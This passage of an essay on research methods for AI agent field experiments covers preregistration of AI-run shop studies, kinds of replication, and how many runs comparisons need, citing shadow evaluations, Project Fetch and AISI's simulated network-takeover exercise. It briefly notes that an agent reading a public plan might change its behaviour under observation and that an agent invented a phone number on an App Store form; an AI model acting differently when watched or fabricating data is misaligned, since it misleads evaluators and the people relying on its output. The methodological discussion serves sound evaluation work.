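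| **Setup** | The team attaches the exact model version, prompts, tools and scaffold version, with a list of dry runs and the changes made after each. |
| **Main comparison** | The difference in profit within each pair, averaged over all ten. The results support the hypothesis if the 95% confidence interval is entirely above zero. |
| **Stopping rule** | Every shop closes after day 56, whatever its profit. A shop closes early only if it runs out of money or staff need to prevent serious harm, and its profit or loss to date still counts. |
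| **Permitted interventions** | Staff may restock shelves, give legally required approvals and restart crashed software by a written procedure. They may not advise on prices, products or customers. They may always step in to prevent harm, and they record every intervention. |
| **Model retirement** | If the provider withdraws the model, the main comparison ends that day in all 20 offices. It goes ahead if at least 42 days are complete. Otherwise the study is incomplete. Any trading with a replacement model is exploratory. |
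| **Planned log question** | When a customer presses for a forbidden discount, how often does the agent grant it? The team attaches the coding scheme and the judge model's settings. |
| **Exploratory log questions** | Everything else, including why some shops did better, what habits the agents developed and whether they suspected a test. |
| **Amendments** | Each has a date, a reason and a statement of which results the team had seen. |

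Ten pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a $200 difference in profit if the difference has a standard deviation of $200 across pairs. The team could estimate the standard deviation from a pilot, but with a pilot of only three pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Vaccaro's template allows for this uncertainty if researchers write the decision rule in advance. For example, the team could commit to 20 pairs if the pilot's standard deviation is between $200 and $300.

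The stopping rule prevents the team from ending the study just because one week's results look good. If the team tested the results every week and stopped at the first significant difference, the risk of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 18%, assuming the weeks are independent.

Ten agent shops would cost $19,000, excluding stock and fridges, at the $1,900 per shop assumed earlier for model usage and staff time. That is about as much as the C compiler project cost. A team that can afford only one shop can still register a plan, but it needs a narrower hypothesis, such as "this shop will make more than $400 in 56 days". The plan would stop the team from redefining profit afterwards, although the result would still come from a single run.

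### Would a plan get in the way of surprises?

The most valuable findings from field experiments have often been ones nobody planned to look for, such as the phone number in CRUX #1 and Claudius's blazer. Writing a plan takes time that the team could spend reading logs, and a team that has promised to answer one question may pay less attention to everything else.

Vaccaro replies that researchers can still report surprises if they label them as exploratory and then test them in a registered follow-up. This works well when another experiment costs a few dollars. A field experiment may cost thousands, so many exploratory findings will probably never get a second test.

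Many surprising findings don't need to be registered in advance, because proof that a behaviour can occur is just as good if nobody planned to look for it. Registration matters when the team wants to claim how often a behaviour occurs or what causes it. The shop plan therefore leaves most of the log open to exploration and restricts only the claims that need a statistical test.

### Can a plan keep up with new models?

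Reviewing a plan can take months, and the provider may replace the model in that time. Registering a plan without review is much faster, but it lacks the early review and promise to publish that distinguish registered reports. In psychology, the evidence for registered reports is the more striking of the two.

Reviewers could instead approve a method that replaces the model's name with a rule for choosing it, such as "the provider's newest model ten days before opening". The approved method could then be reused for later models. A new model may need different prompts, though, so the plan should also limit how long the team can spend adjusting them and allow adjustments only in dry runs.

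Researchers can record changes made after registration in dated amendments. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, point out that following a plan is not always feasible or even desirable, but that researchers must disclose when they depart from it. How well an amendment guards against bias depends on what the team already knew when they made it. Replacing a withdrawn model before anyone has seen the profits leaves much less room for bias than changing the way unsold stock is valued on day 50, after the team has seen a shelf full of metal cubes.

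Fujimura decided to count the pilot as a fifth run after seeing three of the later results, which is the more doubtful kind of amendment, and he reported it as a deviation. The decision made little difference. With four successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the rate at which runs produce a finished paper starts at 40%, and with five out of five it starts at 48%. Readers can work out the result with and without the pilot here, and researchers should report both versions whenever they amend a plan after seeing data.

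### What if the agent reads the plan?

An agent with web access may find a public plan for its own experiment. If it learns that the team will count forbidden discounts, it may refuse them more often. Customers can read the plan too, and some may try harder to get those discounts.

Researchers can register a plan without letting the agent read it. Hofman and colleagues explain that the registration services OSF and AsPredicted can time-stamp a plan while its author keeps it private. The team also has to keep its own copies out of any email account or shared folder that the agent can open.

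A sealed plan is easier to abuse than a public one, because a team could register five plans with different predictions and reveal only the one whose predictions came true. The team should announce at the start how many plans it has sealed and when it will publish them all. The number would be more convincing if the registry itself displayed it.

Sealing the plan also prevents outsiders from criticising it before the run, although an independent reviewer could read it in confidence. For the shop, sealing the log questions and publishing the rest would be enough. The agent already knows that it should make a profit, so it gains little from reading that profit is the main outcome.

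### Exploring some runs and confirming on others

A team can still register new questions about the logs after the shops open. It can randomly choose five of the ten agents' logs to explore and leave the other five unread. If the first five suggest that agents give larger discounts to customers who mention a colleague's discount, the team registers that hypothesis, with a definition and a planned calculation, before opening the remaining logs. This adapts Hofman and colleagues' two-stage template to field experiments.

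The split doesn't weaken the main comparison, which still uses the profits from all ten pairs, but it does limit what the team can confirm in the logs. An effect that would have an 80% chance of being detected with ten runs has only about a 40% chance with five, so a pattern that the second half doesn't confirm may still be real. The staff who monitor the shops each day will also have seen parts of the logs set aside for confirmation, so other people should explore the first half and write the new hypothesis.

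A team with only one run might look for patterns in half of the log and test them on the other half. This offers some protection against chance patterns, especially if the team assigns whole customers to each half, so that no conversation is split between them. But both halves come from the same agent, with the same memory, office and software faults. If the agent wrote "be generous to regulars" in its notes on day 2, both halves will show generous discounts, even if no other copy of the agent would write that note.

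Suppose agents grant 30% of forbidden discounts on average, but the underlying rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each half of a log contains 200 independent requests, the difference between the two halves has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The difference between samples of 200 requests from two separate runs has a standard deviation of about 15 points. The close match between the halves would make the result seem more likely to hold in another shop than it is.

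Splitting the log by date can show whether a habit from the first four weeks continued into the last four, but the two periods are not independent, because the agent enters week five with the notes and customers it had in week four.

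## What does it take to replicate them?

Only a new run can show whether a result holds for another copy of the agent. New runs are expensive and hard to match to the original, but in 2026 a few teams returned to an earlier experiment and repeated quite different parts of it.

### Five kinds of repeat

People use the word "replication" for at least five activities, which support different claims.

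| Kind | What changes | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reanalysing the same log** | The analyst | The report counted and labelled events correctly | Whether the agent would behave this way again |
| **Rerunning the same setup** | Chance and the date | How often this setup produces the result | Why it does so, and whether other setups would |
| **Changing one component** | The model, a tool or an instruction | What that component contributed | Whether it matters in other settings |
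| **Repeating the study with another team** | The people, and usually many small choices | The result doesn't depend on the first team | The reason, if the results differ |
| **Repeating the task with a later model** | The model, and whatever else has changed since | Newer agents can now do the task | How much of the change comes from the model |

Kapoor and colleagues use "replicability" for the first of these, outsiders checking a released log. Researchers in many other fields use it for a new study with new data. Readers told that an agent experiment was "replicated" should therefore check whether an agent ran again.

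A failed rerun also doesn't refute an existence proof. If a rerun of CRUX #1 failed, the original app would still be in the App Store, though Apple would have a better idea of how often to expect such apps.

### The shadow evaluation with a second model

Kirgis and colleagues ran two shadow evaluations, in which agents tackled the research question of an unpublished paper. They reran one because they were worried about "scaffold overhang", where a broken tool or missing instruction hides an ability the model has. For the rerun, they gave the question about an accuracy alarm for tabular models to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent had the same six days and $3,000 in model credits, and nearly the same instructions. If the agent stopped with time and money left, another copy of Sol reviewed the draft and the scaffold set the agent to work again.

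| | Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiments** | Too small to support the conclusions | Too small to support the conclusions |
| **Finding** | Negative, with little that was new | Negative, with nothing that was new |
| **Data** | Mostly real data with artificial changes | Data with a real-world change |
| **Model credits** | About 60% left at the end | All spent in just over two days |
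| **Presentation** | Over the page limit | Badly formatted figures, no appendices |
| **AI self-review** | Reject | Reject |

The team concludes that the rerun reproduced nearly all the failures. That is fair for the experiments and the lack of a new idea, but less clear for the budget. One agent finished with most of its credits unspent, while the other ran out with nearly 100 hours to go. Both count as "poor resource awareness", a category so broad that it covers almost any agent that manages its resources imperfectly. The pace of the research differed too. The Opus agent committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned, whereas Sol spent most of its time trying different hypotheses and scaled one up too late. Readers could judge the match more easily if the team had defined beforehand what counted as the same failure.

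The published grades cover only Opus's two papers, so the verdict on Sol's paper depends more on the team's own reading. That reading is expert but not independent, because one team member, Stephan Rabanser, coauthored the human researchers' paper on the alarm.

The rerun changed both the model, from Opus to Sol, and the scaffold, from OpenClaw to Codex. If Sol had written a good paper, nobody could have said which change was responsible. Sol failed as well, which shows that an agent can fail at this question without Opus or OpenClaw. Changing many things at once is a good way to test whether a result persists, but if it doesn't, it is hard to tell why.

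A second failure is only modest evidence that current agents are bad at such work. If a reader initially thought the first failure was equally likely to be due to a faulty setup, in which case a different setup would succeed half the time, or to the agents being bad at the work, in which case they would succeed 5% of the time, Sol's failure would raise the probability that the agents are bad at it from 50% to about 66%. The team also spent less time tuning Codex than OpenClaw, so a faulty setup could have contributed to both failures.

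To separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, the team would also have to run Sol in OpenClaw and Opus in Codex or a similar scaffold. In an early pilot, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Codex, could not use OpenClaw effectively, which suggests that the combination of model and scaffold matters. Two more runs would cost up to $6,000 in model credits, and an expert would need several days to review the papers.

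### Returning to the robot dog

Anthropic's Project Fetch is a clearer case of repeating a task with a later model. In August 2025, the company randomly assigned employees who weren't robotics experts to a team with Claude or a team without it. Both teams had to connect to a four-legged robot's sensors, program its movements and get it to fetch a beach ball. On its own, Claude Opus 4.1 got stuck on the first step of connecting to the robot.

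In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 attempted most of the same tasks three times without a human partner. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to a new task.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone (average of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four tasks that both teams finished** | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
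| **All five timed tasks** | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12.1 minutes |
| **Lines of code** | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

An effect this large doesn't need many runs. The speed comparison has only one human team in each condition. Another team might easily have been twice as fast, but Opus would still have been about ten times faster. The success rate is less certain. Ilie and colleagues call Claude "quite reliable" on the tasks it can do, but three successes in three attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as low as 29%.

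The headline figure of 20 times faster also excludes fetching the ball. Opus could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but had too little control to bring it back. The human programmers had stopped at roughly the same point. The team also dropped the task that needed a handheld controller, and did not time anyone retrieving the ball with the control program that Claude wrote.

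Most of the improvement probably comes from the model, because no other known change would plausibly explain why Opus 4.1 failed to connect and Opus 4.7 succeeded in 12 minutes. Ilie and colleagues don't say how many attempts Opus 4.1 had, or whether it had the same scaffold and as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. They could have checked whether the model made the difference by running Opus 4.1 again alongside Opus 4.7, and three extra attempts at such a short task would take an afternoon.

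### The second charity campaign

The AI Village's second fundraiser shows how hard it is to repeat a task when the outcome depends on the public. Tekofsky attributes the drop from about $2,000 to $510 mainly to waning human interest, but repeating the fundraiser also introduced differences from the original.

AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) includes the message that started the second campaign. An organiser told the agents that the Village had set the same goal a year earlier and asked them to see how far they would get this time. This gave them a record to beat, which the first group of agents did not have. The agents then found a figure of $232 on an old campaign page and mistook it for the first year's total, which was $1,984. Twelve days after the start, when they had raised about $300 and believed they had beaten the record, an organiser corrected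 them. Until then, the mistake may have led them to work less hard, or the apparent success may have encouraged them.

The organisers tried to make the two campaigns comparable. They matched the hours and, because only four agents had taken part the first time, kept most of the Village's agents out. The excluded agents played a role-playing game during those weeks. If some of them had run a separate campaign instead, the organisers could have compared older and newer models appealing to the same public. But with 17 donors in all, the simultaneous campaigns would have competed for very few people, and one large donation from a friend could have decided the result.

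The second campaign also had less human involvement, because people could no longer write in the agents' chat. Tekofsky describes it as fully autonomous for this reason. But according to AI Digest's summary, which Claude wrote, the agents still followed advice from one supporter, who reported faults on the campaign pages, proposed making a game and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel.

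The lower total shows that AI agents raising money for charity don't reliably raise as much as they did the first time.

### Shops in more than one city

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs went from one office machine to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. These sites differ in nearly everything, so having several of them does less to make a result general than it otherwise would.

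SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, used Claude Sonnet 4.6. People signed the lease and helped with permits. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, then found an employee at the last minute. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, the agent that runs the café. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

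Both agents overlooked a basic practical requirement of the business, and employees limited the damage in both places. Such mistakes are therefore less likely to come from one shop's circumstances. But the same company built and described both systems, and people remember failures like the exploding eggs better than correct orders. Comparing the share of each agent's orders that staff had to cancel would show whether the two agents make such mistakes at similar rates.

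Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' founders want to use their San Francisco shop to find out where the agent fails and to improve benchmarks. They don't present it as an attempt to estimate average profits. Varied sites are good for finding failures, because a café reveals problems that a boutique wouldn't. They are much less suitable for measuring whether one version of the agent is better than another.

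Independent replication may become easier. Slashdot reported in September 2026 that Andon Labs was opening up its platform. Another team could use it to check whether the company's choices and staff had affected the results, although any fault in the shared software would affect both teams.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Field experiments are seldom repeated enough to compare success rates, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published success rates for a simulated cyberattack. The exercise, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 of 10 for a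 newer version of the same model.

Two equally good versions would often produce a gap as large as the one between three successes in ten and six in ten. Chance alone would divide nine successes at least this unevenly between two groups of ten about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.37). The exact 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates, 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, also overlap widely.

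The test doesn't show that the versions are equally good, either. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each would produce a significant difference only about 12% of the time. A team that tried to replicate the improvement with the same number of attempts would probably find no significant difference, even though the improvement was real.

AISI has other evidence that the newer version is better. That version completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never did. If the earlier version also had ten attempts, a combined test of the two exercises gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive.

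The next table shows how many runs a team needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two prices are roughly those of CRUX #1 and Anthropic's C compiler.

| True success rates | Runs per version | Total at $1,000 a run | Total at $20,000 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 | $84,000 | $1.7 million |
| 40% and 60% | 97 | $194,000 | $3.9 million |
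| 50% and 60% | 388 | $776,000 | $15.5 million |

These are standard approximations. Fisher's test is stricter and would need nearly 50 runs per version to distinguish 30% from 60%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, so field experiments can realistically detect only very large changes in success rates, such as the one in Project Fetch.

Measuring partial progress can reduce the number of attempts needed. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. If the standard deviation between attempts were five steps, about a dozen attempts per model would be enough to detect that six-step difference. But this only helps if the steps measure something that matters. An attacker who completes 31 steps may still not control the network, and an agent that fills in nearly all of Apple's forms still hasn't published an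 app.

### Cheaper ways to repeat

Several designs can reduce the time or cost of repeating an experiment, but each requires an assumption beyond those needed for a full set of separate runs.

**Parallel copies.** A team can start ten copies of an agent on the same day instead of running them one after another. This saves months, though little money, and all ten run in the same season with the same software. It assumes that the copies don't affect each other and that the week is typical. If a server fault or a news story affects them all, their results will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies provide about as much information as four independent runs. Ten copies that submit similar apps to Apple in one week could also make its reviewers suspicious, when a single copy wouldn't.

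A team can branch a run by saving the agent's files, memory and conversation at one moment and starting several copies from there. In CRUX #1, for example, it could save the virtual machine just before the agent reached the phone number field in Apple's form, then have 50 copies fill in the form and stop before submitting it. This would be an inexpensive way to estimate how often an agent in that position invents a number.

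However, the result applies only to that saved state. To generalise, the team has to assume that the state is typical, or save states from several separate runs. Suppose a complete run costs $1,000, of which $800 comes before the saved state. Ten runs with four branches each would cost 10 × ($800 + 4 × $200), or $16,000, compared with $40,000 for forty complete runs. If outcomes on branches from the same run have a correlation of 0.3, the forty branches give about as much information as 21 independent runs, which would cost $21,000. At a correlation of 0.6, they give only as much as about 14, so the team would do better to spend the $16,000 on 16 complete runs.

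This correlation depends on when the branches start. In the shadow evaluation on the accuracy alarm, the Opus agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction afterwards. Branches started at hour 20 would all have inherited that decision, while branches started at hour 5 could have shown whether another copy would have persisted with a better idea.

Branching also requires an environment that the team can restore. The team can copy a virtual machine, but it can't recreate a customer's state of mind after an hour-long argument with the agent.

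**Pooling across sites.** A *hierarchical model* treats the sites as different but related. Each site has its own true result, and these true results vary around a common average with standard deviation τ. If site *i* reports a result *yᵢ* with standard error *sᵢ*, the model estimates its true result as:

*wᵢyᵢ* + (1 − *wᵢ*)μ, where *wᵢ* = τ² ÷ (τ² + *sᵢ*²)

Here μ is the average over all sites. Suppose shops make an average of $20 a week, with a τ of $30, and a new shop reports a loss of $100 with a standard error of $40. The new shop's result gets a weight of 900 ÷ (900 + 1,600), or 0.36, so the model estimates a loss of about $23. Some of the reported loss is probably bad luck, and the model uses the other shops' figures to correct for part of it.

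This assumes that, before seeing the results, the team had no reason to expect one site to do better than another. That might be true of ten similar office fridges, but it isn't true of an office vending machine, a boutique with a $7,500 monthly rent and a Swedish café. Their profits shouldn't be pooled, though it might be reasonable to pool a measure such as the share of orders that staff cancel. Even then, three sites are too few for a useful estimate of τ.

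**Simulation with field checks.** Simulated customers cost little, so a team can use them to measure how often something happens and use a few field runs to check realism. Suppose a shop agent grants forbidden discounts in 12% of 1,000 simulated conversations and 20% of 200 real ones. The simulation clearly underestimates the rate, but the team might still use it to compare prompts. A new prompt then lowers the simulated rate to 6%. The real rate will fall to 10% if the prompt halves the rate in both settings, or to 14% if it removes six percentage points in both. The simulation alone can't show which will happen, or whether the prompt will work on real customers at all.

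AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI doesn't claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. More attempts would give a more precise success rate on the simulated network but wouldn't make the network more realistic.

### Retired models and a changed world

An exact rerun needs the original model, and developers eventually withdraw their models. The newest models can be just as hard to test. Ilie and colleagues tried Claude Mythos Preview on the robot tasks but couldn't make a fair comparison because of their own setup and the way Anthropic served the model. Kirgis and colleagues left out Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. A model's name isn't always enough to identify it, since AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview under one name.

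One partial solution is to include the same open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, in every round of an experiment. Because the model stays the same, changes in its scores would show how much the task or surroundings had changed. The model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, and a task it always fails can't be used to measure these changes, so the team would need to include some tasks it can sometimes complete.

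The web is harder to preserve, and its growth has already affected the shadow evaluations. The human researchers' paper on personality traits became public after the experiment, so an agent that repeats the task with web access could look up their answer. Blocking the paper wouldn't help if a later model had been trained on it. Old pages can also mislead an agent trying to repeat an experiment, as with the Village's $232.

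People also learn from the first experiment. The CRUX team rightly warned Apple before publishing, so reviewers may be looking for similar apps when a second agent submits one. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters now know that forged board minutes work. Recruiting new customers solves only part of this problem, because they may have read the article.

Researchers also have little to gain from repeating their own work. Newspapers will cover the first shop run by an AI, but probably not the fifth identical one. Repeats also need funding. OpenAI supplied credits for the rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kirgis and colleagues reported it as a section of their original paper. This is a sensible model for other teams, because a repeat included in the original budget doesn't have to attract a publisher by itself. Funders could also require a repeat before paying for a larger first run.

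### Repeat the question or the conditions?

Because exact reruns face so many obstacles, one alternative is to test the same question with a different setup. Most people want to know whether AI agents can do research, and few care whether Opus 4.8 in one version of OpenClaw would fail the same research task again. A similar failure with another model, task and team is better evidence about agents' research ability than ten identical reruns.

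Other work gives this view some support. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI Village's agents chose their data badly when training a model, and a benchmark whose organisers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up. Both problems also occurred in the shadow evaluations, on different tasks. The sources aren't fully independent, because Tekofsky, who reported the Village experiment, coauthored the shadow-evaluation paper.

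But the result of repeating a question is easy to explain away. If it agrees with the first result, researchers can call the finding robust, and if it disagrees, they can blame any of the differences between the two experiments. If the agents in the second charity campaign had raised $3,000, it could have counted as a success for newer models. They raised $510, which could be explained by the novelty having worn off. Both interpretations may be correct, but a test provides very little evidence for a claim if no result could count against it. The team should say before the repeat which results would change its mind.

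Exact reruns are also needed to judge whether two results differ by more than chance. If one shop makes $300 and a second, in another city with another model, makes $100, chance alone could explain the difference if the same shop can easily make $300 in one run and $100 in the next. Even three or four reruns of a cheap part of the task would give a rough idea of this variation.

Repeating the question is therefore the better choice for a broad claim that has held up so far, such as that agents struggle with open-ended research. For a claim that one model is better than another, or that agents have improved since last year, some conditions have to stay the same. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. They need new papers because published ones are contaminated, but if the grades rise, the new questions may have been easier. Running Opus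 4.8 on a few of the new papers would help them check whether they were.
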